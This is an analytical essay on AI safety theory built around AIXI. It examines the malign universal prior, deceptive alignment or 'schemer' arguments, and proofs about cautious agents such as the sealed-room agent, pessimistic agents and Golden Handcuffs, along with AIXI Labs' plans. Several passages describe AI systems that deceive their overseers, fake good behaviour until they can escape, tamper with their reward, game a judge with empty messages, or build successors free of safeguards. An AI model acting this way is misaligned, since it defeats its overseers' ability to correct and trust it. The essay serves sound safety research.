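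In July 2026 Wyeth and Ebtekar announced AIXI Labs, a safety organisation that studies variants of AIXI and plans to test the results on agents built from language models. They believe agents that keep learning and pursue reward over long periods will become more like AIXI as they grow more powerful. They admit that this claim needs to be more rigorous and that they don't know how closely such agents will resemble AIXI. Wyeth provisionally takes a more modest view, that AIXI is the simplest model rich enough to contain the problems of aligning superintelligence.

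A commenter on the announcement argues that although theorists can define a series of agents that converges on something like AIXI, current training methods won't necessarily produce such a series. Companies train models on human text first, then use reinforcement learning on short episodes with rewards that are fairly hard to tamper with. People can judge a short episode more easily than a lifetime of behaviour, and the earlier training on text may make it easier to predict what a model will learn from the reward. The commenter adds that people learn what others want even though they know their senses can deceive them.

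Language models resemble the newer embedded agents in one way, since both learn to predict a single sequence of their own actions and observations. But *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* points out that its agents update exact Bayesian beliefs over one unbroken life, while developers train language models by gradient descent on many separate episodes. Suwandi, citing Wyeth and Hutter's work on joint prediction, adds that learning to predict whole transcripts does not guarantee good predictions of how the world will respond to an agent's actions.

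The commenter has the better case about current systems. The AIXI arguments become more relevant if developers reward models for results that take months to appear, because those results are harder to judge and a model will have more to gain from controlling the judgement. The commenter expects developers to lengthen tasks only while reward still teaches models what people want, but commercial pressure could lead developers to accept a worse reward signal. More convincing evidence for AIXI Labs' view would be a series of agents, trained by methods like today's, that get better at learning what people want until one starts to ignore the signal.

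## Does a preference for simple programs favour deceptive or hostile ones?

Two arguments in alignment theory hold that a preference for short programs could be dangerous, though both compare description lengths that nobody has measured. Christiano argued in 2016 that the universal prior is "malign", because some of its short programs simulate universes whose inhabitants would manipulate anyone relying on its forecasts. The other argument is that if neural network training favours simple models, it may favour one that only pretends to share its developers' goal, because its real goal can be simpler than the one they intended.

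### Universes inside short programs

The universal prior penalises a program for its length but not for its running time. A short program that takes billions of years to simulate a universe can therefore have more weight than a longer one that makes the same predictions in a second.

In *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Mark Xu (2020) restated Christiano's argument and estimated how short such a program could be. Xu's example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to simple rules. People have written these rules in 6, 32, 39 or 96 bytes, depending on the programming language. Xu allows another 8 bytes for a starting pattern and 2 for an instruction to output one cell's state at regular intervals. Using the 6-byte version, the total is about 16 bytes, or 128 bits, though Xu gives a range of 10 to 1,000 bytes. The low figure is a guess, since nobody knows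 whether such a small starting pattern could lead to intelligent life.

Suppose intelligent beings do evolve in a universe of this kind and work out its laws. They notice that the laws are simple, so a program that simulates their universe has a large weight in the universal prior. They can control the program's predictions by controlling the places from which it reads its output. They simulate other universes until they find people who are about to use the prior for an important decision. They copy those people's data into their own output, which makes their program fit the data perfectly. At the critical moment, they output a false continuation that leads to the decision they prefer.

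Xu argues that a program that predicts honestly and then lies needs no extra code for the switch, because the program contains only the laws of a universe, and the inhabitants of that universe come up with the plan themselves.

The regret bound doesn't rule this out, because it limits a predictor's total loss but not when the loss occurs. If manipulation makes the predictor assign the true outcome a probability of one in 1,000, the loss is only about 10 bits, even if the error could decide a war.

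### Counting the bits

The hostile program competes with a direct one, which simulates our universe and reads the data from the right camera. The laws of our universe may also be short, but the direct program has to specify where the camera is and how to turn its physical state into bits. The hostile program can read from a more convenient place, because the inhabitants can choose where to put their message. However, they have to choose our data from all the predictions they would like to influence. If there are N of these and they divide their efforts evenly, choosing ours takes log₂ N bits.

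The table shows how the comparison might work. Christiano once used 1,000 and 600 bits as examples of the program length needed to read the output, and the other figures are invented.

| Part of the description | Direct program | Hostile program |
|---|---|---|
| Laws and starting conditions | 300 bits | 300 bits |
| Where and how to read the output | 1,000 bits | 600 bits |
| Inhabitants attempt it (1 chance in 1,000) | – | 10 bits |
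| They choose our data from 2¹⁰⁰ targets | – | 100 bits |
| Total | 1,300 bits | 1,010 bits |

The hostile program has 2²⁹⁰ times as much weight as the direct program here. If there were 2⁵⁰⁰ targets, the hostile program would total 1,410 bits, and the direct program would have 2¹¹⁰ times as much weight as the hostile one.

Xu argues that the inhabitants could narrow down their targets. They would care only about important decisions, which Xu guesses are about one in 1,000. They would also concentrate on people whose universal machine gives their own universe a short description, perhaps one universe in a million to one in a billion. Together, these restrictions save them 30 to 40 bits.

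Xu also points out that describing an important decision might take a megabyte, which leaves plenty of room for a universe that takes 1,000 bytes to describe. This supports the argument less than it seems to, because only the difference in length between the two programs matters, and the hostile program may need most of the same megabyte to identify that decision too.

### Could the inhabitants control the output?

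The inhabitants cannot see which parts of their universe the program outputs. In a later exchange with Christiano, a critic described a small Turing machine with 80 output instructions, each of which could write a 0, write a 1 or do nothing. That gives 3⁸⁰ possibilities, or about 127 bits of uncertainty, and the inhabitants have no evidence about which is correct. Christiano replied that they could send the same message in many ways at once, for example through high-energy experiments and the arrangement of stars. A rule for reading an ordinary camera on Earth would be just as arbitrary, and nobody would have designed the camera to match it.

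The critic also proposed an honest competitor, a program that looks for data people are using in important decisions and predicts what comes next, and guessed that it would take about 30 bits to specify. For the hostile program, the critic guessed 18 bits for intelligent life to emerge, 18 for the output not to have started too early, 40 for the inhabitants to find the right channel, 15 for them to decide to imitate important data, and 5 for them to decide to lie. These add up to 96 bits, which would give the honest program 2⁶⁶ times as much weight.

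Christiano answered that a civilisation could build a signal that was easier for a program to find than an important decision. The critic then cut the estimate for finding the channel from 40 bits to 25. The figures are so tentative that this one revised guess changed the odds by a factor of about 30,000.

### Machines, computing time and trust

The choice of universal machine affects every entry in the table, and Leike and Hutter saw no prospect of agreement on one. Xu illustrates the problem with an imaginary version of Python in which every letter of code must appear ten times in a row, except inside quotation marks. The shortest way to write most programs is then to put ordinary Python inside quotation marks and run it. Similarly, if a machine is awkward for describing our universe, the shortest description might go through another universe. Xu suggests choosing the machine at random,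 using obscure details of history, so that outsiders would need a lot of effort to predict it. This could remove the advantage they get from targeting machines that favour them.

Computing time is a more serious obstacle. In *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?* (2024), the blogger nostalgebraist points out that the universal prior is uncomputable, so beings in a computable universe cannot simulate anyone who uses it. They could simulate people who use an approximation, but a practical approximation would favour fast programs. Under Schmidhuber's speed prior, where each doubling of the running time halves a program's weight, a simulated universe that needs 10⁶⁰ steps to produce its first forecast loses about 200 bits. A program that simulates our universe would also lose many bits, so the program with the most weight would probably be a shortcut that simulates neither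 universe.

A commenter replied that manipulation doesn't require a full simulation. An expert advising a government can guess what will make officials trust one adviser over another without building a copy of the government. This is a fair point about influence in general, but a rough understanding of the user would not be enough here, because the simulated beings' program gains weight only if they reproduce the user's data exactly.

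People might also refuse to use the prior once they know the argument. Xu notes that if everyone refused, nobody would have a reason to manipulate it. That reason would return if some civilisation had enough computing power to use a close approximation of the prior before anyone there had thought of the danger.

Wyeth originally objected that the argument doesn't describe an attack, because if correct reasoning implies that we are probably in a simulation, we should believe that we are. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025) explains why Wyeth partly abandoned this view. Solomonoff induction does not include the assumption that the predictor is part of the world it predicts. Without that assumption, the data could just as well come from the inside of a star as from a camera attached to a decision-maker. The hostile program explains why the data come from a decision-maker,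 since its inhabitants are interested only in decisions. People already know that they are part of the world, so they don't need this explanation.

Wyeth still doubts that the argument works. The other universe would need simple laws, life that evolves fairly early, a great deal of computing power, and inhabitants who care strongly about influencing other universes. The program would also have to specify when they intervene. Few moments have short descriptions, so the threat shrinks as time passes without an intervention. Wyeth guesses that the prior is probably not malign in practice.

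David Matolcsi (2024) argues in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* that the danger doesn't depend on Solomonoff induction. Suppose people ask a superintelligent predictor whether, ten years from now, their president will approve of a decision to go to war with aliens. The predictor concludes that simulations of this moment far outnumber the real event, and that the simulators probably prefer the aliens' values. It therefore predicts that the president will regret going to war. Matolcsi thinks people should instead ask which decision has the best expected results. A decision in the real world affects far more than one in a brief simulation, so the real world should count for more even if it is less probable.

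In a review posted below Xu's essay, Vanessa Kosoy likewise argues that the problem could affect any sufficiently powerful AI that looks for simple explanations of its own observations. Matolcsi concedes that it probably won't matter in practice for some time.

Christiano's argument depends on whether an inhabited universe and a way to read its output have a shorter description than a pointer to the predictor that receives our data. Description lengths vary with the choice of universal machine, so there is no definite answer until one is chosen. For the hostile program to affect a real predictor, the predictor must also be able to run it or reason about it in detail. A neural network does a limited amount of computation for each symbol, far too little to simulate a universe.

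### Simple goals in trained models

The argument about neural networks doesn't need other universes. In the talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Evan Hubinger (2022) considers a model that understands what its developers want but has a different goal. The developers would change the model if it misbehaved during training, so it behaves well until it can safely pursue its own goal. Hubinger calls this deceptive alignment, and others call such a model a schemer. During training, it behaves exactly like a model that has the intended goal, so the training data cannot determine which one will result.

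The outcome then depends on the biases of training. Hubinger gives the example of a network that learns to separate blue objects of one shape from red objects of another. The network could use either colour or shape. When researchers swap the colours, they find it has learned to use colour.

Hubinger divides a model's complexity into its knowledge of the world, its ability to plan, and its goal. Any model that does well on hard enough tasks needs much the same knowledge and planning ability, so the difference in complexity comes from the goal. The lengths in this table are invented.

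| Model | Contents of its goal | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Intended values built in | A full description of what the developers want | 10,000 bits |
| Intended values by reference | A pointer to its knowledge of what they want | 60 bits |
| Deceptive | Any long-term goal that makes good behaviour in training useful | 20 bits |

If each extra bit halved a model's probability, the deceptive model would be 2⁴⁰ times as likely as the one with a pointer. One objection is that the deceptive model must also refer to what the developers want to be able to imitate good behaviour. It would then need both the pointer and its own goal, 80 bits in all, which would make it less likely than the model with only the pointer. A possible answer is that the deceptive model can work out from its own goal that it should please the developers, so it doesn't need to store this separately. But it then has to do that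 reasoning whenever it acts, so a bias towards fast computation would make it less likely.

The saving might also be too small to matter. Suppose a model's knowledge contains 2⁵⁰ concepts, about a quadrillion. A 50-bit address can pick out any of them, so if the intended goal is one of these concepts, choosing a simpler goal saves at most 50 bits. About three parameters take up that much storage, in a network that may have a trillion. Under an exact universal prior, 50 bits would still change the odds by a factor of about a quadrillion, but nobody knows whether training is sensitive to such small differences.

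The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines these arguments in the 2023 report *Scheming AIs*. He complains that discussions of simplicity are often vague about what it means and how training selects for it. He also considers a more direct counting argument, that training has more possible schemers to find because schemers can have almost any long-term goal, while models that don't scheme need fairly specific goals to earn high reward. He puts more trust in a looser version, that the possibility of scheming deserves serious weight because there seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer. He puts the chance of scheming at about 25% if developers use standard methods to train goal-directed models sophisticated enough to scheme.

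### Does counting describe training?

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks cannot generalise. They give the example of a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 of the 100 million possible problems. The number of functions that fit those 992 problems has more than 430 million digits. Almost all of these functions give wrong answers to the other problems, yet the network could add numbers it had not seen.

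Belrose and Pope also cite experiments in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks to fit their training data but fail on new data. Such networks are often close to the ones that ordinary training finds, but ordinary training doesn't produce them. In one case, ordinary training reached 98.5% accuracy on new data, while the spoiled networks stayed below 53%, with 50% expected by chance. The result of training is therefore not a random pick from all the functions that fit the training data.

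This is a strong objection to counting functions, but it doesn't work against counting programs. A program that can add might take 1,000 bits. One that only stores the 992 answers needs about 14,000, because each answer is one of 19,999 possible sums. If we chose each bit of a program by tossing a coin, we would be about 2¹³⁰⁰⁰ times as likely to get the program that can add. Counting programs therefore predicts that a learner will generalise, which is why Solomonoff induction works. But it gives an honest model no such advantage over a deceptive one, because both have learned the task and differ mainly in their goals.

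Belrose and Pope also object to arguments from simplicity. A short description makes a model likely only if the description language gives short codes to the models that training tends to produce. Calling deceptive models simple in that language just assumes that they are likely. This is again the problem of choosing a universal machine, and it seems to rule out settling the question by intuition. An experiment could still settle it by measuring which models training favours.

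They also doubt that a trained model has a separate goal that training could replace with a simpler one. They think a model learns many habits, which people describe as a goal when that helps predict its behaviour. They imagine a hospital system that generates many plans for an operation and picks the one with the lowest predicted risk of a lawsuit. Given more plans, it would probably find ones that fool the risk predictor, such as endlessly cleaning the operating theatre. It would not blackmail administrators into cancelling operations, even though that would also prevent lawsuits. The example shows that searching for plans that score well need not produce a schemer. However, a model trained to plan over long periods might have a more unified goal than this system.

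The comparison with overfitting has another weakness. Researchers can detect overfitting by testing a network on new data, and they have spent decades choosing methods that avoid it. A good enough schemer, by definition, passes the tests its developers can run, so success in avoiding overfitting is weaker evidence that training will avoid scheming. However, *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* points out that counting arguments apply only when there is no strong reason to expect the rarer outcome. Training on many examples of good behaviour might provide that reason.

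### Which kind of simplicity matters?

The simplicity argument also assumes that training reaches much the same kind of model whatever path it takes. As evidence against this, Hubinger cited copies of the language model BERT that sometimes behaved very differently on new tasks after further training on the same data. As evidence for it, Hubinger cited some networks trained on arithmetic that eventually settled on an exact method after a long period of poor results on new problems. Hubinger leaned slightly towards thinking that the path doesn't matter much. If it does, the order in which a model acquires its goals and learns about its own training could matter more than the length of its goal's description.

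Mingard and colleagues measured a simplicity bias that supports part of the premise, but their seven-input functions are far too small to represent a goal or a plan to deceive. If training favours small circuits, as Jacot's result suggests it might, it penalises computation as well as description length. A deceptive model could then be at a disadvantage if it saves a few bits in its goal but needs extra circuits to work out how to behave. This penalty may be small for models that write out their reasoning, because they can reuse the same circuits for many steps.

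Belrose and Pope add that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change slightly, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply when it notices that it can escape. This may be an obstacle to scheming, but a capable model might already distinguish tests from real use for other reasons. Its change in behaviour could then depend on one clear internal signal, even if the text differs only slightly.

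Li and Teng's theorem about rare tasks is relevant because opportunities to escape could be rare in training. If they are, a model could have an almost ideal average loss and still behave badly when one arose. The theorem shows that this is possible, but it doesn't show that training tends to produce it.

The argument about trained models depends on whether gradient training favours the model whose goal has the shortest description when several models behave equally well. The measured preference for simple functions makes this possible, but nobody has measured whether it extends to goals. Even if it does, a pointer to the intended goal might be as short as any alternative, or the disadvantage of the extra reasoning that deception requires might outweigh the advantage of a simpler goal.

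## Can safety be proved for universal agents and carried over to real ones?

Since 2019, Cohen, Hutter and others have modified AIXI in several ways and proved that the resulting agents avoid particular kinds of harm. These agents are incomputable or far too slow to run, and the proofs rely on assumptions about the agents' hypotheses, their surroundings and the people who guide them. The papers report no tests of these guarantees on a trained system.

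### An agent confined to a room

AIXI has a reason to seize control of its reward because it plans for its whole lifetime. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, designed an agent that would gain nothing from power over the outside world. It runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who types in its observations and rewards. The agent works in episodes and tries to maximise only the current episode's reward. Opening the door ends the episode and sets any remaining rewards to zero. The agent could still persuade the operator to do something outside, but by the time the operator left the room, it would have received all the reward it tries to maximise.

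In some episodes, a human mentor chooses the actions, and this is more likely the more the agent expects to learn from the mentor. The agent starts with a finite amount of uncertainty, so it has only a finite amount to learn, and the mentor's share of episodes falls towards zero. Cohen and colleagues proved that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would, provided its hypotheses include the true environment and the mentor's true behaviour. Meeting that condition requires such a large set of hypotheses that no computer could run the agent.

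The sealed door leaves one loophole. The reward is a number in the computer's memory, and someone could change it after the episode. As with the magic box and its camera, the agent cannot tell from untampered rewards whether what counts is the number the operator typed or the number in memory. An agent that believed the number in memory was what counted might trick the operator into tampering with the computer later.

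Cohen and colleagues therefore penalise hypotheses for the memory they use to simulate events during an episode. A hypothesis that tracks only the room should need less memory than one that also tracks the outside world. They proved that with a severe enough penalty, the agent will very probably eventually plan only with hypotheses that give it no reason to interfere outside the room.

The proof assumes that accurate but dangerous hypotheses need more memory, and the evidence for this is only indirect. Among programs that scored above the median on a public leaderboard of reinforcement learning tasks, those for larger environments used more memory. The theorem also does not establish when the agent becomes safe, or rule out that it will deceive the operator, who can reward an answer only for being convincing. Cohen and colleagues do not consider such deception dangerous, so they think people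 could fix it by trial and error. That seems too relaxed, since the operator may act on a wrong answer after leaving the room.

### Planning for the worst plausible case

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, made the agent cautious instead of relying on the room. The agent collects its models of the world, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability exceeds a chosen level β. It then picks the plan with the best worst-case result among those models. It can also ask a mentor, either a person or a program known to be safe, to choose an action.

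In this invented example, the agent has three models and two plans, with values on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | Probability | Value of the usual plan | Value of the new plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| B | 26% | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| C | 4% | 0.6 | 0 |

An ordinary Bayesian agent averages over all three models. It values the usual plan at 0.57 and the new plan at 0.73, so it tries the new plan despite a 4% chance of disaster. With β at 0.95, the pessimistic agent keeps models A and B. Under these models, the worst-case value is 0.5 for the usual plan and 0.4 for the new one, so it stays with the usual plan. With β at 0.6, it would keep only model A and choose the new plan.

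To decide whether to ask the mentor for help, the agent draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor at random from its current beliefs. It asks for help if the mentor's value in that world exceeds the agent's own worst case by more than a random margin. Suppose the agent is sure the mentor would follow the new plan. If it draws model A, the mentor's value is 0.9, which is 0.4 above the agent's worst case. With a margin drawn evenly from 0 to 2, the agent asks one time in five when it draws A and never when it draws B or C, or 14% of the time overall. If the mentor then follows the new plan and earns a reward, this rules out model C. Enough evidence against model B would lead the agent to adopt the new plan itself.

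The safety proof considers an event E that has never happened. One of the agent's possible models matches the true world until E happens and then gives zero reward forever. No data can count against this model relative to the true one before E occurs. As long as the agent keeps it, any plan that causes E immediately has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent does something else or asks the mentor. The probability that the agent itself ever causes E for the first time is at most

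(1 − β) / w,

where w is the prior weight of the model that predicts disaster after E. If w is one in a million, keeping this probability below 1% requires β to be above 0.99999999.

The designers do not have to describe E, or even be able to recognise it. But the theorem assumes that the agent's hypotheses include the true world and that a program within set limits on time and memory could recognise E from the agent's history. The theorem also does not rule out the mentor causing E.

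This agent deliberately uses the effect of a dogmatic prior, which Leike and Hutter had identified as a flaw in AIXI. The possibility of permanent punishment stops the agent from doing anything unprecedented, and the mentor does the exploring. In the long run, the agent performs at least as well as the mentor and almost never asks for help, though Cohen and Hutter could not prove how quickly this happens.

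The agent does not just imitate its mentor. For example, if the mentor chooses heads or tails at random but heads earns twice as much, the agent learns to favour heads at any level of β.

### Staying close to an imitator

Developers who train language models by reinforcement learning often penalise a model for moving too far from its base model, which has learned to predict human text. The penalty uses the KL divergence, which measures how much evidence an observer would get, on average, that the new model rather than the base model was choosing the actions. If the base model takes an action one time in 1,000 and the new model always takes it, the divergence is about 10 bits. If the people whose text trained the base model would never take that action, the new model's divergence from them is infinite, but its divergence from the base model, which sets the penalty, is still only about 10 bits.

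Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, proved that this gap can be dangerous when the imitator is a Bayesian mixture of all computable hypotheses. Any hypothesis about how a trusted person behaves can be extended with an instruction to start maximising reward after some event E. If E has never happened, the new hypothesis fits the data as well as the original. It is longer only by the description of E, the reward, a search for good plans and a number that the search needs. If these take 100 bits, the imitator must assign reward-maximising behaviour a share of at least about 2⁻¹⁰⁰ after E. An agent can then switch to that behaviour for a one-time penalty of about 100 bits, however long it continues and whatever the person's actual character.

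More training data helps very little. As the agent's history grows, the simplest event that has yet to happen becomes more complex, but more slowly than any computable function that grows without limit. The theorem covers any utility function, including the sum of future rewards. It is cause for alarm only if one also accepts that nearly maximal reward would require something harmful, such as taking control of the reward signal.

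Cohen and colleagues looked for a similar effect in Mixtral, an open language model. In simulated conversations, the trained agent played a teacher and the base model a student. The agent earned more reward when a separate program judged the student's replies positive. It had a total divergence budget of 10 or 20 nats for a 256-token conversation (a nat is about 1.44 bits).

With the larger budget, the teacher learned to send empty messages. The student then sent empty replies, which the judging program gave a neutral score of 0.5. Most of the budget the teacher used went to the first few empty messages, because after those the base model predicted more of them. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it rated the base model's teaching above the 20-nat agent's 88.7% of the time.

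With a budget of 10 nats, an agent can always do something that the base model would do in only about one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubted that real teachers would fall silent in this way even that often, so the agent was probably further from human behaviour than from the base model. The experiment supports the idea that a small initial divergence from the base model can switch an imitator into a simple, repetitive pattern. It does not show that such agents find catastrophic plans, or that plans with nearly maximal reward are simple in general.

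The proposed remedy is a more pessimistic imitator, which Cohen, Hutter and Neel Nanda had described in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021). It keeps a set of plausible hypotheses about the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If three hypotheses give an action probabilities of 50%, 40% and 0%, the imitator gives it 0%. These lowest probabilities can add up to less than 100%, and the imitator asks for help with the remaining probability.

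As long as the set includes the truth, the imitator never makes an action more likely than the demonstrator would. Staying close to this imitator therefore keeps an agent at least as close to the demonstrator. The imitator also needs help less and less often. But Cohen and colleagues could not test the remedy in 2024 because nobody knew how to approximate it efficiently. They suggested that several models trained together might be a first step, but were reluctant to rely on them where catastrophe was possible, since all the models might miss the hypothesis that matters.

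### Golden Handcuffs

In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) make an agent cautious by widening the range of rewards it considers possible. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior allows for rewards as low as −L. After a long run of good rewards, the agent sees little to gain and much to lose from trying anything new. A mentor takes over whenever the agent's expected value falls to −1 or below.

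If the agent gives probability p to receiving −L forever, its expected value is at most 1 − (L + 1)p. With L set to 999, a one in 500 chance of this disaster is enough to call the mentor. The universal prior supplies such fears automatically, because it includes short programs that behave normally until some simple event and then give −L. The agent's own planning will never cause an event E before a mentor has done so if

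L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C),

where K(E) is the length of the shortest program that recognises E, and C is a constant that depends on the universal machine. This improves on the 2020 result, which held only with high probability and gave a weaker bound in more complex environments. The mentors must still be safe, even in situations that another mentor's actions have created.

The agent also occasionally lets a randomly chosen mentor take over, to learn what the mentors know. Ebtekar and Cohen proved that it eventually matches or beats its best mentor at almost every step. The number of steps on which it falls noticeably short grows only slightly faster than T^(2/3), where T is the total number of steps. For a million steps, T^(2/3) is 10,000.

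The constants make this less reassuring. Ebtekar and Cohen's bound on the sum of the squared shortfalls includes the term 6(L + 1)²T^(2/3). Since no shortfall can exceed 1, the bound is uninformative until T exceeds 216(L + 1)⁶. If K(E) + C is only 20 bits, L must be about a million, which makes the bound uninformative for the first 3 × 10³⁸ steps. The agent might learn far sooner, but the proofs do not guarantee both protection from moderately complex events and good performance within a realistic time.

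Each extra bit in the description of an event also doubles the required L. A short program may be able to recognise some disasters, but harm to people could be much harder to specify from an agent's observations. The agent avoids good surprises as well as bad ones, so it may be unable to achieve anything its mentors could not. Ebtekar and Cohen also point out that the agent might build a successor without the handcuffs, and that a mentor who then took over the original agent might be unable to stop the successor.

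### Replacing the ideal predictor with a learned one

Any practical version of these agents would have to plan with a learned model. Such an agent may face rare tasks, as in Li and Teng's bound, and it may also choose actions that were uncommon in training, which Suwandi's October 2026 analysis covers.

Suppose that one training episode in 1,000 involves a certain task, and that the training policy takes a certain action one time in 1,000. If the average error η is 0.001 bits per episode, the extra prediction error after that action in that task can be of the order of

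0.001 × 1,000 × 1,000 = 1,000.

The two factors multiply only if the agent can tell from its history which task it faces before it makes the prediction. If all the tasks still look the same, a mistake affects them all and shows up in the average, so the limit is of order 1. Suwandi proved that the larger penalty is unavoidable for infinitely many computable environments within a single universal mixture. Using a computable predictor does not remove this penalty.

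A prediction error that is negligible on average can still make a planner choose wrongly every time. In one of Suwandi's examples, an agent makes 20 two-way choices, which gives about a million action sequences. All but one give a 50% chance of reward. The exception gives 25%, but the model predicts 75%. A training policy that chooses at random hardly ever tries that sequence, so the average error is less than a millionth of a bit. The planner always chooses it because its predicted chance of reward is the highest.

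A further bound covers agents that mostly stay in familiar situations. Let δ be the chance that a plan leads to a situation more than c times as common under the plan as it was in training. With rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, the error in the plan's estimated value is at most about

δ + √(0.35 · c · η).

If δ is 2%, c is 10 and η is 0.001, this comes to 0.079.

Golden Handcuffs widens the range of rewards, which multiplies the error by L + 1. With L at 999, an error of 0.079 becomes 79. The mentor takes over at a value of −1 and the highest possible value is 1, so even an agent with good reason to continue is at most 2 points above the threshold. If the same error limit applied to every plan, the mentor would make every decision under a rule that allowed for the full uncertainty. Guaranteeing that the agent could ever act alone would require an error below 0.002 on the original scale.

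Unusual situations make this harder. If a history occurs in one training episode in 1,000, the prediction error that follows it can be 1,000 times the average. A decision to call the mentor may also matter most in these situations.

Even a learned agent that calls the mentor at exactly the right times may be unsafe. Suwandi gives an example with two equally likely tasks and two actions. The first action always succeeds in the first task and fails in the second, while the second does the reverse. The ideal agent values both actions at 0.5 and breaks the tie by choosing the first. A learned agent that slightly overrates the second action chooses it instead. Neither agent calls the mentor, but in the first task the ideal agent always succeeds and the learned agent always fails.

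The example depends on an exact tie, and the learned agent does better in the second task, so it is no worse on average. The example does not contradict the Golden Handcuffs theorem, which covers only the ideal agent. But it means that a safety proof for a learned version would have to cover the actions between calls to the mentor as well as the calls themselves. All of Suwandi's results describe what could happen under stated assumptions, and the paper does not test whether trained networks meet them.

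### AIXI Labs and the move to language models

AIXI Labs hopes to adapt such designs for agents built from language models. It describes itself in a job advertisement as a small non-profit based in London. Wyeth is its executive director, Hutter its research director and Ebtekar its founding research scientist. Its funders include the Alignment Project of the UK government's AI Security Institute and AISTOF, a fund for AI safety work.

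One main aim of AIXI Labs is to use theory and experiments to strengthen the scientific case that superintelligence could threaten humanity's survival. The other is to build prototypes of safer agents, drawing heavily on Cohen's work, and persuade leading AI companies to adopt the methods. The founders argue that AIXI is so general that conclusions about it, once confirmed by experiments, can apply to more powerful future systems.

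They are less confident about the second aim, which they think could plausibly succeed only if superintelligence takes somewhat longer to arrive and alignment turns out to be easy. They don't know how limits on computation affect a learner's preference for simplicity, or whether some other predictor would be a better ideal than Solomonoff induction. Wyeth now thinks superintelligence may be quite near, partly because an earlier view about the limits of language models led to poor predictions of their progress.

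In *The AIXI perspective on AI safety*, Wyeth accepts that results about AIXI will hold for real systems only in the long run, if at all, and so hopes to transfer guarantees that can survive large constant factors. The calculations for Golden Handcuffs suggest this will be hard, because a large constant can make a guarantee useless. Reinforcement learning also produces a model that acts without revealing an explicit plan or estimate of future reward, and Golden Handcuffs needs such an estimate to determine when to call the mentor. Wyeth suggests looking for practical substitutes, such as software that detects unfamiliar situations, or training on short-term feedback to discourage long-term plans.

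The Mixtral experiment is the closest this line of work has come to a test on a language model, and it tested a way safety could fail. The leaderboard data supported one assumption behind the sealed-room agent, but nobody built that agent. Ebtekar and Cohen say experiments will have to determine whether Golden Handcuffs can be safe enough and useful enough for real tasks. According to the job advertisement, new staff would help build the laboratory's capacity for experiments "essentially from scratch".

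Some commenters on the announcement worried that the research could make AI more capable before making it safer. One asked whether a working variant of AIXI would likely turn out well, and whether the founders had a plan for discoveries that increased capabilities. The commenter also suggested combining Monte-Carlo AIXI with a language model that would propose actions and write reward programs. The reply was that the group already had much the same idea, called MC-AIXI-LLM.

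The founders said they would, if anything, argue against training language models to be more like AIXI. They conceded that the concern had some basis, since people who had studied AIXI went on to important jobs at leading AI companies. In their view, engineers usually discover new capabilities before theorists explain them, and only useless research could be completely free of this risk. Programs built directly on AIXI have performed poorly, so a sudden breakthrough from the equation itself seems unlikely. Combining AIXI's planning methods with a capable language model could be riskier, because the language model would supply the knowledge that those programs lacked.

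Another objection is that training might produce a model with some goal other than reward, and a reward of −L might not deter such a model. Wyeth replies that a capable system trained for reward on a very wide range of tasks may generalise to pursuing reward itself, but is not certain of this. The proposed safeguards therefore depend on a prediction about training that none of the theorems proves.
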